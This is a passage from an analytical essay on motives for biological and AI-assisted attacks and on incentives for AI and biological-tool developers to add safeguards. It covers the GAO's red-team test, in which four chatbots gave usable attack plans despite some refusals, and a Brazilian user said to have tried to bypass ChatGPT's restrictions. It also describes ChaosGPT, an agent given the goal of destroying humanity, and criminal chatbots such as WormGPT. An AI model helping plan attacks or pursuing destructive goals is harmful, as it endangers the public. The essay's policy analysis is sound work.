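A website that news organisations linked to Bartkus expressed a similar preference. It argued that death should come sooner rather than later, but preferably peacefully and not through disease or an accident. This is only slight reassurance about his creed, because his own bomb was violent and injured four people who had not consented to it.

Other people want humanity to disappear for the sake of nature. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, asks only that its supporters not have children. Analysts writing in CTC Sentinel were more concerned about violent groups. They thought COVID-19 might encourage apocalyptic cults and some radical environmentalists, extreme right-wing groups and Islamist extremists to consider biological weapons, while deterring most other terrorist groups.

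### What the choice of a bomb shows

Bartkus's beliefs were close to an omnicidal motive, but his bomb could kill only people near one building. The simplest explanation is that he wanted to make a statement. He tried to broadcast the explosion online. The clinic was closed when he attacked it, so it would have been a strange target for someone whose main aim was to kill as many people as possible, let alone everyone. The eggs and embryos stored inside survived.

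So the bombing is reasonably good evidence that a person can favour the end of humanity without trying to bring it about. It is much weaker evidence that the bomber would have turned down a pathogen if he could have got one.

Suppose an attacker can choose between a bomb, which has a 90% chance of delivering his protest, and a biological attack, which has a probability p of killing everyone. Write E for the value he places on the protest and V for the value he places on extinction. If the two plans cost him the same, he prefers the bomb whenever

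V < (0.9 / p) × E

If p is one in a million (an invented figure), he will choose the bomb unless he wants extinction at least 900,000 times as much as he wants to protest. We can therefore infer almost nothing from his choice about how strongly he wants extinction. If better tools raised p to one in 10,000, the threshold would fall to 9,000 times, and some people who now choose bombs would change their minds. We don't know whether Bartkus would have been one of them, or whether he ever thought about disease. He may simply have used what he knew. His father told reporters that his son had experimented with small rockets and smoke bombs as a boy.

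In at least one case, people with a similar aim did choose biology. In January 1972 Chicago police arrested two college students, Allen Schwandner and Steven Pera, who led a small group with ecological beliefs. They had planned to kill most of humanity with germs and repopulate the world with a few chosen survivors, but later narrowed the plan to the Chicago area. Two recruits informed on them before they had used any germs.

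Three of the four people in the recent cases either died in their own attack or, in Brazil, allegedly wrote about wanting to die. Prison and the risk of infection are unlikely to deter such people much. AI could reduce their main obstacles, which are the cost and difficulty of the attack.

But a wish to die may not last as long as a biological project would take. Less than four months passed between Bartkus's questions to the chatbot and his death. Aum spent three years on biological weapons, with money and a staff, and failed. Someone in a suicidal crisis is more likely to use what he can get quickly, such as a gun, a vehicle or a bomb. AI would have to shorten the biological work a great deal before time stopped being an obstacle.

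### The man OpenAI reported

The Brazilian case is unusual because the police learned about it from a chatbot company. For about two months in 2026, a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo sent ChatGPT messages that police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then take his own life. OpenAI reported the messages to the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The state police received the case on 16 June and arrested him three days later, believing he meant to act the next day.

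His alleged motives were mixed. He had hardly any contact with the boy beyond paying child support. According to Correio Braziliense's *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (2026), the police chief in charge, Brenno Andrade, said that the farmer no longer wanted to pay and did not want his own mother pursued for the money after his death. Money therefore played a part, as in the murders for inheritance that Carus counted, and the intended victim was likewise one particular person. In other messages, the farmer wrote that he liked seeing people suffer and that killing four criminals at a drug-dealing spot would make him famous in his town.

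Police say he also asked about ricin and about attacks on schools, churches and police officers, and tried to bypass ChatGPT's restrictions. In one message he claimed that he had offered someone 50,000, presumably in Brazilian reais, to kill him and his son, and that the person had refused because the boy was a child. Officers found four bottles of an unidentified substance and a knotted rope at his home.

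He denies intending to hurt his son. His lawyer told the BBC that if talking nonsense to an AI were a crime, everyone would go to prison. A court released him on 13 August because the investigation had taken too long, but ordered him to wear an electronic tag and stay away from the boy and his mother. Prensa Libre's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* explains that Brazilian law normally punishes a crime only once someone has begun to carry it out, so police are examining his phone for signs that he really contacted a hired killer.

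OpenAI gave the police his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and would not tell the BBC why. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, objects that a remark that looks like a plan in an extract may look like venting or fantasy in the full conversation. Missing context also limits what researchers could learn about motive from chat records. Such messages record a person's wishes more directly than the emails from which investigators inferred the motive of Bruce Ivins, the main suspect in the anthrax letters, but people type many things they will never do.

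The gap also matters for capability, because nobody outside OpenAI can say whether ChatGPT helped him, refused or tried to calm him down. There is a similar dispute over a 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI into whether ChatGPT had played a part. OpenAI says the chatbot gave only public information and did not encourage anything illegal.

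Andrade said the report about the farmer was the first of its kind his state had received and only the third in Brazil. OpenAI says it may notify the police when it detects a credible and imminent risk of harm to others. That rule works for a man who names a victim and a date, but someone working slowly towards a pandemic would have neither, so a company that followed the rule closely might not report him until very late.

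### The MI5 warning

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, warned about beginners on 13 October 2026, and his warning was mainly about capability. Of the ways people might misuse AI, he gave the most weight to biological weapons.

His claim about motive attracted less attention. For about 25 years, he said, many terrorists "would dearly love to have some kind of capability" with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but had found it hard to get, LBC reported. If he is right, the difficulty of getting these weapons has kept the number of attacks down. That contradicts the extended version of the no-profit argument, in which terrorists avoid such weapons because they have no use for them.

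His claim is plausible for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, which both tried to get such weapons. But he grouped three kinds of weapon together, and someone who wants ricin or a radioactive device may have no interest in an epidemic. Nothing he said in public suggests that the terrorists MI5 watches want a contagious disease.

The terrorists that MI5's head described as using AI so far had ordinary aims. MI5 had caught some of them trying to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods, in some cases with drones. A year earlier, he had said that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and had cautioned against exaggeration and scaremongering, according to Antena 3's *Șeful MI5 avertizează*. By 2026 he was more worried about biology, though he announced no new biological case. He may have been responding to better AI models or to intelligence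 he could not discuss. MI5 has since set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026).

Islamist terrorism is still MI5's main terrorist concern, followed by a growing threat from the extreme right. LBC's *'In this new world, we should expect to be tested'* (2026) quotes McCallum as saying that the service had recently investigated a radicalised 13-year-old. A child like that may have a violent motive but almost no technical ability. It is unclear whether the motive would last through the years of work that a biological weapon has so far required.

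### The Government Accountability Office test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested how chatbots respond to a user with some skill who wants to commit violence. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a plan for killing many people with an explosive device and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four showed some resistance, such as refusing requests or suspending an account, but all four gave usable information in less than 12 hours.

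GAO published its findings on 18 November and called the plans "largely viable". A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosives would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). But one chatbot set a date for attacking an event that was not taking place, and others supplied inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers.

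The results are evidence that safeguards can fail against determined investigators, but weaker evidence of uplift. GAO did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, as Anthropic pointed out, and its investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. The sample was also very small. Even if the four tests had been independent trials of the same task, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate just under 50%.

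The models have changed since then, too. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses with its newer GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI says the newer model mostly refused more often or offered safer alternatives, but nobody outside the company has checked this.

The test shows nothing about motive, because GAO supplied it. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes the auditors describing the harm they could have done "had we been malicious actors". The same limitation applies to an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens. The researchers stressed that having this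 information was far from being able to make a pathogen.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO report, said that without action by Congress a major attack using AI was a question of "when – not if". The Las Vegas and Palm Springs cases give her claim some support for bombings, because both men wanted to cause an explosion and asked a chatbot about it, but much less for a pandemic. GAO did not test a biological plot, and its results fit Olvera's argument that AI also helps people who choose conventional weapons. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, noted that a chatbot can't go to the shop for its user. Having to obtain everything themselves is a larger obstacle for attackers who need a laboratory than for those who need a van.

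The companies also responded inconsistently to the suspicious conversations. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

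## Small developers of open models and biological design tools

The four chatbots in the GAO test belong to large, well-funded companies, and each put up at least some resistance. Many other AI models come from university laboratories and young companies with much less to spend on safeguards. Some are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Others are biological design tools, which learn from biological data and predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. If one of these models helped somebody start a pandemic, its developer would almost certainly not have wanted that, but might have left out a safeguard because it cost money and most of the danger fell on other people.

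The no-profit argument does not cover small developers or resellers of access to Claude, because both can save money even if the attacker earns nothing.

### Developers who want harm

No AI developer is known to have released a model in order to cause mass death, so the worry about murderous developers is still hypothetical. The lack of known cases is only modest reassurance, because people can alter an open-weight model in private, and a group like Aum would have no reason to announce it.

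ChaosGPT is the closest thing to a case, though it looked more like a stunt than a weapon. In April 2023 an anonymous person gave five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality, to Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 break a goal into steps and work through them. The program searched the web for the most destructive weapons, identified the largest hydrogen bomb the Soviet Union ever tested, and posted threats on Twitter. It also asked a second AI agent for help, but that agent refused. Twitter suspended the account, and nobody was hurt.

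ChaosGPT offered its creator no obvious way to make money, except perhaps from the audience for its videos. The creator may have been joking, curious or trying to warn people. As with the early computer viruses, a weak motive was enough for someone to make it. The stunt provides little evidence about who would attempt a pandemic, because its creator presumably knew that the program could not destroy anything.

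### The judgment-proof problem

Developers who want to save money are easier to find, and economists have a well-developed theory about them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that might cause more harm than they could pay for. Lawyers call them judgment-proof, because a court judgment cannot take money they do not have. Shavell's simplest example is a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident and owe $100,000. That person would lose no more from a $100,000 liability than from a $30,000 one.

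Suppose a small firm worth $5m releases a biological design tool. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody will use it to cause $100bn of harm, and a $2m safeguard would remove the risk entirely. (All these figures are invented.) Society's expected loss without the safeguard is:

$100bn / 10,000 = $10m

The safeguard is therefore well worth buying from society's point of view. But the most the firm can lose is $5m, so its own expected loss is:

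$5m / 10,000 = $500

A firm that cares only about money will buy a safeguard that removes the risk of an accident only if it costs less than the firm's expected loss. That loss is p times L or p times y, whichever is smaller, where p is the chance of the accident, L is the harm and y is the firm's assets. For example, the firm will not spend $2m to avoid an expected loss of $500. The table applies this rule to firms of different sizes.

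| Firm's assets | Firm's own expected loss | Buys the $2m safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| $5m | $500 | No |
| $1bn | $100,000 | No |
| $20bn | $2m | Just breaks even |
| $200bn | $10m | Yes |

With these figures, a firm worth $1bn behaves just as badly as the one worth $5m. A firm is judgment-proof when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets. Such firms are usually small, but the harm from a pandemic could exceed the assets of any company. COVID-19 cost the world economy more than a hundred times the harm in this example.

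Shavell distinguishes two effects. The firm takes too little care, as in the example, and it may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. If no safeguard existed and the firm expected to earn $1m from its tool, it would release the tool even though the expected harm to everyone else was ten times the profit.

The legal rule also matters a little. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so Shavell finds that negligence gives judgment-proof firms a stronger incentive to be careful. If the safeguard only halved the risk but satisfied the law, it would save the firm $250 under strict liability and the full $500 under negligence, both far less than $2m.

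The firm's expected liability might be lower than $500, because a court would have to accept that the tool had contributed to the outbreak and might hold the attacker responsible instead of the developer. The owners would also be exposed to the outbreak, but $100bn of harm spread evenly over the world's population comes to about $12 per person.

### Possible remedies

A law could require the firm to buy insurance. If the insurer can check for the safeguard, the result is close to ideal. Full cover would cost at least $10m without the safeguard and almost nothing with it, so the firm would either pay $2m for the safeguard or abandon the product. The firm would not buy full cover voluntarily, because nearly all of the premium would cover losses that the firm would never have to pay itself.

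Compulsory insurance works badly if the insurer cannot check how careful a firm is. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) explains that a firm whose premium does not depend on its behaviour has less reason to be careful once it has cover. An insurer could fairly easily verify that a developer restricts access to a tool, but verifying that the restriction makes a pandemic less likely would be much harder. Insurers also need a reliable estimate of the chance of disaster, which nobody has. Nor would any single insurer accept a liability of $100bn. American nuclear power companies get round part of this problem by buying limited private cover and promising to contribute to a common pool after an accident, while the law caps their total liability.

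A law could instead allow only firms with a minimum level of assets to release such tools. Shavell shows that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm, because a higher one would exclude people whose work is worth more than the risk it creates. In this example, a firm would need $20bn in assets before buying the safeguard was in its own interest, and a minimum that high would exclude nearly every university and start-up, including those designing vaccines.

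Making directors or investors personally liable puts more money at stake. Shavell notes that this helps if they have assets and can control what the firm does. A director with $2m in savings would raise the total expected loss from $500 to $700. An investment fund with $10bn would add $1m, still only half the cost of the safeguard. Directors would probably be more cautious than these expected losses alone would justify, since few people treat a small chance of personal ruin as a matter of a few hundred dollars.

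Criminal law can deter people who have nothing left to lose in a lawsuit. But the threat of prison after a disaster has the same weakness as a threat to take the firm's money, because the disaster is so unlikely. Penalising the firm for not having the safeguard would work much better. If inspectors had a 50% chance of noticing that the safeguard was missing, and the firm would then lose its whole $5m, the expected penalty would be $2.5m, and the firm would pay for the safeguard. This is the main advantage of regulating safety directly, but, as Shavell says, the regulator has to know which precautions are worth requiring.

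Reputation can also help, because researchers or journalists may expose a careless developer long before anyone is harmed. But to justify a $2m safeguard, the chance of losing the whole business to such exposure would have to be at least 40%. Customers may also insist on safety. A large drug company has far more to lose than a start-up and could refuse to buy from careless developers, but it may care more about keeping its research private and about whether the tool works on the viruses it studies. People who download a free tool have no contract with the developer and little influence over what the developer does.

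The example also assumes that the safeguard removes the risk, which may be false if attackers can use other tools. If ten developers offer equally useful tools and only one adds a safeguard, a careful attacker turned away by that developer would use another tool. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its own safeguard would achieve little, although safeguards on all ten tools might achieve a lot. Neither insurance nor liability solves this problem unless it applies to all the developers.

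### Who builds biological design tools

Sandbrink (2023) introduced the term "biological design tool" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. He argued that chatbots mainly make existing knowledge available to more people, whereas design tools could let skilled people do more, perhaps including creating pathogens worse than any in nature. He also considered bioterrorism with a designed pathogen unlikely, for much the same reasons as Pinker.

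The best survey of these tools is Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Epoch AI's researchers searched about 34,000 papers, using AI models for much of the sorting, and identified 1,196 AI models relevant to biology released since September 2024. Universities built most of those with a known developer, followed by research institutes and companies. Most came from the United States or China. Companies are much more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI considers notable. The researchers know little about what drug companies build for their own use.

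Most of these models are small compared with chatbots, and about one in five adapts an existing model. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) points out that many developers need only modest computing resources and public data, and that nobody can recall a tool after its developer has released it openly.

Epoch AI found documented safeguards on only 3.2% of the models, and more than half of the models with safeguards were general-purpose chatbots from the leading companies. Among all such chatbots, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models, or about 17 of nearly 1,200. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment. The share with safeguards has barely changed since 2025, when *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, reported safeguards on fewer than 3% of more than 360 models.

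These percentages overstate the problem because they include tools that probably need no safeguards, such as a program that predicts whether a drug will dissolve. The largest categories in Epoch AI's database are protein engineering and small-molecule design, mostly for ordinary research and medicine. How developers handle the tools that could cause serious harm matters more.

### The index of risky tools

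In 2025, RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed the risks of AI-enabled biological tools in a Global Risk Index. They identified more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 of the 57 Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning the tools should get a closer look. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

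Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), summarising the index in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that eight of the 13 tools with potentially dangerous abilities (61.5%) were fully open source. The index showed no correlation between how much a tool could help with misuse and how easy it was to get.

Developers who fully considered the risk to strangers would probably restrict the more dangerous tools more often. The lack of a correlation is what we would expect from the judgment-proof problem. But the index covers only 57 tools, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Developers may also have been unaware of the danger, or have judged that the medical benefits outweighed it. We can't tell from the index which explanation is right.

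RAND is now building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which is meant to assess new tools as they appear. It had published no results when RAND described the project. One part will be a calculator that estimates a tool's risk from details the developer enters. This should help developers who have not thought about misuse, but it gives no new incentive to those who have and do not want to pay to prevent it.

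Researchers also disagree about how much risk exists. Peppin et al. (2025), some of whom work for the AI developer Cohere, concluded that the research available at the time did not show an immediate biological risk from either chatbots or biological tools. Chan and colleagues, writing more than a year later, still knew of no published study in which researchers had confirmed that a new human pathogen designed by AI worked. If the chance of disaster is one in a billion instead of one in 10,000, society's expected loss in the example above is $100, and the firm is right not to spend $2m.

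### Why academics publish openly

A professor who releases a free tool may earn nothing directly, but gains citations, collaborators and a better chance of the next grant. Other scientists can check the work and build on it. ESM-2, an openly released protein model, became the basis for 58 other models in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI's criteria for a notable model, such as more than 100 citations or publication in Nature or Science, are much the same as what university hiring committees look for.

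The gain is a profit motive in the broad sense, as it was for the scientists at Biopreparat, and other scientists press developers to release their work. In May 2024 Nature published a paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, without the code. Hundreds of scientists complained that they could not verify the results, and the company released the code for academic use six months later. They had a good argument, since a method that nobody else can test is poor science. But a researcher who withholds a tool for safety reasons can expect similar complaints.

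Safeguards bring academics few rewards. A $2m safeguard would cost more than many entire research projects, and a funding agency that paid for a protein model may not pay for a year of security work on it. A version of the judgment-proof problem can also arise even at a wealthy university. In the earlier example, a university with $50bn would face an expected loss of $5m, so it should want the safeguard. But a small research group usually makes the decision, its members would not pay the damages, and the university's managers may never have heard of the tool.

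Some developers take precautions anyway. The Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, assessed the risks of its Evo 2 genome model before release and left certain viruses out of the training data. The company behind ESM3 did something similar with the open version of its protein model. In 2024, more than a hundred protein designers signed a set of voluntary commitments on responsible research. So some academics respond to concern from their peers, though signing a statement is much easier than restricting a successful tool.

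Sandbrink writes that open release makes further progress easiest and sometimes helps outsiders understand the risks, and that exclusive access could leave poorer institutions and countries behind. But once the parameters are public, the developer can no longer make anyone keep the safeguards. NTI's *Developing guardrails for AI biodesign tools* describes intermediate options, such as building protections into the tool or giving different users different levels of access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, which only selected researchers can use, as an example of restricted access.

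Companies can often justify such restrictions on commercial grounds, because the tool is also a trade secret. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND researchers are more concerned about open tools from academia than about companies' own tools, and this commercial incentive may be one reason. The profit motive may make companies more cautious here than scientists who want to share their work.

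Large developers share responsibility for this problem. Many of the advanced tools are hard to use without training in both biology and programming. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, warns that general-purpose AI agents could help people choose and operate them. The harm might then depend on both a free academic tool and a commercial agent, and each developer could blame the other. The Forum concludes that no single organisation can manage the risk. This is probably true, but it is also convenient for an organisation whose members would otherwise bear more of the responsibility.

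### Why companies give models away

Companies that release general-purpose open-weight models usually hope to make money from something other than the released model. A company that sells cloud computing benefits when more people run AI models on its servers. A start-up can quickly become well known by releasing a free model, then charge for support or for its next model. A firm that is behind its competitors can hurt them by giving away what they sell.

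A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study how the model works. Users also need not worry that the developer will raise the price or withdraw the model. These benefits may well be larger than the expected harm, but the developer has little reason to work out whether they are. It receives part of the benefit through its reputation and its other sales, and it bears almost none of the harm if someone misuses a copy.

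Developers of open-weight models can take precautions before release, while they still control the model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a deliberately harmful version to see how far a malicious user could get, and judged that it fell short of the company's threshold for high risk in biology. Smaller developers may not be able to afford such a test.

Recent estimates put open-weight models a few months to about a year behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the pandemic-prevention organisation SecureBio, describes a test of how well models refuse dangerous biological requests while answering harmless ones. A few closed models had the strongest safeguards, but SecureBio argues that these safeguards provide little practical security if capable open-weight models answer the same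 questions.

This argument is strongest for a patient attacker. If an open-weight model matches today's best closed model in eight months, a safeguard on the closed model delays that person by eight months. The delay still has some value, because governments can use the time to improve their defences and people in a suicidal or murderous crisis may not wait. General test scores are an imperfect guide to ability in biology, where an open-weight model could be further behind than it is in programming, or not behind at all.

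### What buyers of criminal chatbots want

Chatbots sold to criminals offer some evidence of how people use models with few restrictions. In mid-2023 a seller on hacking forums began advertising WormGPT, which he said he had built on GPT-J, a free open-weight model from 2021. He charged roughly €60 to €100 a month. Another seller offered FraudGPT for $200 a month. Both sellers promised help with convincing fraudulent e-mails and malicious software.

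Researchers at Indiana University later examined 212 criminal services based on language models. Nearly all offered to write malicious code, many offered to write fraudulent e-mails, and fewer offered to create scam websites. The researchers estimated that WormGPT had earned about $28,000 in two months. Advertisements show what sellers expect customers to pay for, not necessarily what customers buy, and some of the products were probably frauds themselves. Still, a seller who had found many customers for help with mass killing would presumably have advertised it.

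WormGPT's creator, a young Portuguese programmer, told the journalist Brian Krebs that he had blocked some subjects, including murder, kidnapping and drug trafficking. He closed the service in August 2023 and blamed the publicity. His restrictions may not have worked well, but they made commercial sense, because a customer planning a murder pays the same subscription as one planning a fraud and attracts far more police attention. DarkSide's ban on attacking hospitals followed similar reasoning.

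All this supports the no-profit argument about buyers, since most people who pay for a criminal chatbot want to steal money. But like a reseller of access to Claude, the seller has little idea what each customer intends, and a model that helps with fraud may also help someone who wants to kill. Hobbyists also publish altered open-weight models for free, often because they find refusals annoying or want to write violent or sexual fiction. They have no subscription income to protect, and nobody can revoke access once someone has downloaded the file.

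### Large developers and competition

In the earlier example, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would readily buy the $2m safeguard. This fits Epoch AI's finding that nearly all the leading chatbots have safeguards. Large developers also have well-known names, many employees who could complain, and governments watching them.

The calculation changes when the safeguard is expensive. Suppose a company worth $500bn could pause for six months, which would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the company by 1 in 10,000. That reduction in risk is worth $50m to its owners. If competitors used the six months to take customers worth $50bn, the pause would cost the owners a thousand times as much as it saved. Competition can therefore threaten a company's business more than a catastrophe does, even when the company has a great deal to lose.

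Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is the clearest example of this pressure. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause developing more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy omits that promise. Anthropic would now consider delaying only in narrower circumstances, and only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

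That argument could be right, since the total risk could rise if the pause moved customers to a developer with weaker safeguards. But a company that only wanted to keep its customers would say the same thing, and every developer can make this argument about its competitors. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes company safety frameworks in general as vulnerable to competitive pressure. None of this involves wanting a catastrophe, and Anthropic kept many other commitments, including regular public reports on risk. But the change shows that even a company founded by people worried about catastrophe will weaken an expensive promise when its competitors have not made the same one.

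A rule that applied to every competitor would remove much of this problem, because nobody would lose customers by obeying it. The recent American rules cover the largest developers but mostly leave out the small ones.

### Laws that exempt small developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500m that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Smaller companies that train models of that size have lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to use the same revenue threshold. A 2026 Illinois measure, SB 315, also uses $500m.

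In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a similar threshold for federal law. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500m a year from AI or spend over $1bn a year on AI research and development. They would cover Anthropic and its main competitors.

One good reason for such lines is that much of the cost of compliance is the same for any firm. If reports, tests and lawyers cost $1m a year, that is 0.2% of the revenue of a firm earning $500m but half the revenue of one earning $2m. Heavy requirements could therefore protect the largest companies from new competitors. Another reason is that the most capable general-purpose models have cost enormous sums to train, so a regulator with few staff can cover most of them by watching a handful of companies.

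The judgment-proof problem suggests the opposite policy, because small firms have the least to lose in a lawsuit and direct regulation therefore matters most for them. Revenue is also a poor measure of risk for a developer that gives its model away, since millions of people could use the model while the developer earns very little. A university may earn no revenue from its tools.

Thresholds based on computing power miss almost all biological tools. The biology-specific models for which Epoch AI could find estimates used at most about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Anthropic's proposed minimum and a hundredth of California's. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* questions whether computing power is a good guide to the danger of such tools. It also argues that voluntary rules are less likely to work among many research groups in different countries than among a few large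 companies.

Governments have tried other approaches. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ training operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. This would have covered Evo 2 but not the many smaller tools. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but it also lets the European Commission designate models below that threshold because of what they can do. Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capability may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train.

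A capability threshold for biology would not have to burden most small developers. The RAND and Centre for Long-Term Resilience index covered 57 of the most advanced tools, and more than half needed no immediate action. A government could require a risk assessment, and perhaps controlled access, only for tools that resemble the 13 rated Red, and it could pay for the work when the developer is a university. Someone would have to test the tools and keep the list up to date, and developers in other countries could ignore the rule. Eight of the Red tools were already fully open, and for those the rule could restrict only their successors.

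## Putting a number on intent: a model of lone attacks

Controls on dangerous tools cost money and slow legitimate research, so it matters how many people would use such a tool to start an epidemic. Pinker thinks hardly anyone would, and Bostrom thinks a few would be enough, but neither gives a number. Righetti (2025), of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, tried to supply one in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He wanted to turn the results of capability tests into a yearly risk.

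His estimate covers only what he calls lone wolf attacks, by one to five people who mean to cause harm and take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation. He counts Bruce Ivins as an example and excludes Aum. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years, so it could be far smaller than a pandemic. His best guess for the baseline, before AI gives attackers much help, is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year, or about one every 670 years.

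### The six parameters

The model multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people of a given type who could afford to try.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus under good laboratory conditions.
- O is the share of those people who could also handle the practical side, such as avoiding the police.
- R is the share who would set out to cause an epidemic in a given year and spend at least a month on it.
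- E is the chance that a release leads to an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Only R concerns intent. Righetti estimates A, L, O and R separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a first degree in science, engineering or mathematics (called science graduates here), and everyone else with enough money.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
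| People who could afford to try (A) | 150,000 | 20m | 200m |
| Could make a known virus (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Could also handle the practical side (O) | 65% | about 40% | about 40% |
| Could succeed at both | 22,000 | 100,000 | 49,000 |
| Would try, per million people a year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected attempts a year | 0.0066 | 0.0030 | 0.0005 |

(For the last two groups, he puts O at 26% in one place and 50% in another. The 40% here is what his head counts imply.)

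### The baseline sum

The bottom row adds up to 0.0101 attempts a year, or about one attempt a century by somebody capable of succeeding. Righetti gives each attempt about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic:

0.0101 × 20% = 0.2% a year

That is close to his published figure of 0.15%. He gave each input a range, ran the calculation 100,000 times with values drawn at random from those ranges, and published the median, or middle result. His ranges are lopsided, with a small chance of very high values, which pull the average well above the median. If the possible values were 1, 2 and 12, for example, the median would be 2 and the average 5. The head counts in the table seem to be averages, because they add up to 171,000 while he gives a median total of 89,000. Combining them with medians therefore gives a result that only roughly matches his published median.

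The difference matters more for deaths. He assumes that an epidemic would kill 2.5m people on average, and 0.15% of that is 3,750 a year, but his published figure is 2,000, which is again a median. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the average, which would be roughly 8,000 deaths a year if the results are as lopsided as most of the inputs.

The uncertainty is much larger than either discrepancy. His 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, or one every 5,000 years to one every 71.

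Biology PhDs make up 13% of the capable people in the table but account for 65% of the expected attempts, because he thinks they are ten times as likely to try as science graduates. He argues that they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed, and he mentions Ivins, but one case is weak evidence for a factor of ten.

### Where the intent figures come from

Nobody can measure R directly, so Righetti compared several indirect estimates. The last column of the table shows the expected number of attempts at each rate among the world's 20m science graduates. Most of those attempts would fail, because only about one graduate in 200 could succeed.

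| Source | Attempts per million people a year | Among 20m science graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Past plots with biological agents | 0.01 | One every 5 years |
| Plots to assassinate a US president | 0.0025 | One every 20 years |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.0005 | One every 100 years |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | 0.01 to 100 | From one every 5 years to 2,000 a year |
| Rate in his main model | 0.03 | One every 20 months |
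| Rate in his appendix | 0.001 | One every 50 years |

For past plots, he used a database that records 13 people who pursued biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. About half of those whose education is known had a degree. He divided that half by 30 years and 21m science graduates to get an annual rate per graduate. Most of these people might never have wanted an epidemic, which would make the rate too high, but the database also misses undiscovered plots. He assumed the two errors roughly cancel.

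His colleague Rose Hadshar tried a stricter count. She looked for groups since 1970 that would probably have tried to start an epidemic if biology had been easier, and found one strong case, Aum, and six possible ones. The possible ones include al-Qaeda, Islamic State and RISE, the Chicago students who planned to kill most of humanity in 1972. Her count implies about a fifth of the rate that the database does. Even this count isn't limited to lone attackers as he defines them, because several of the groups were too large.

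Assassination plots are a useful comparison because they are also rare and dangerous, and usually earn the plotter nothing. There have been 32 known plots against US presidents since the Second World War. With an average of about 175m American adults over that period, this comes to one plot a year for every 400m adults, or 0.0025 per million. The main text of the report gives 0.1 per million, apparently because it divides all 32 plots by 400m people, as if they had happened in a single year. This apparent slip makes the evidence for a high rate seem stronger than it is.

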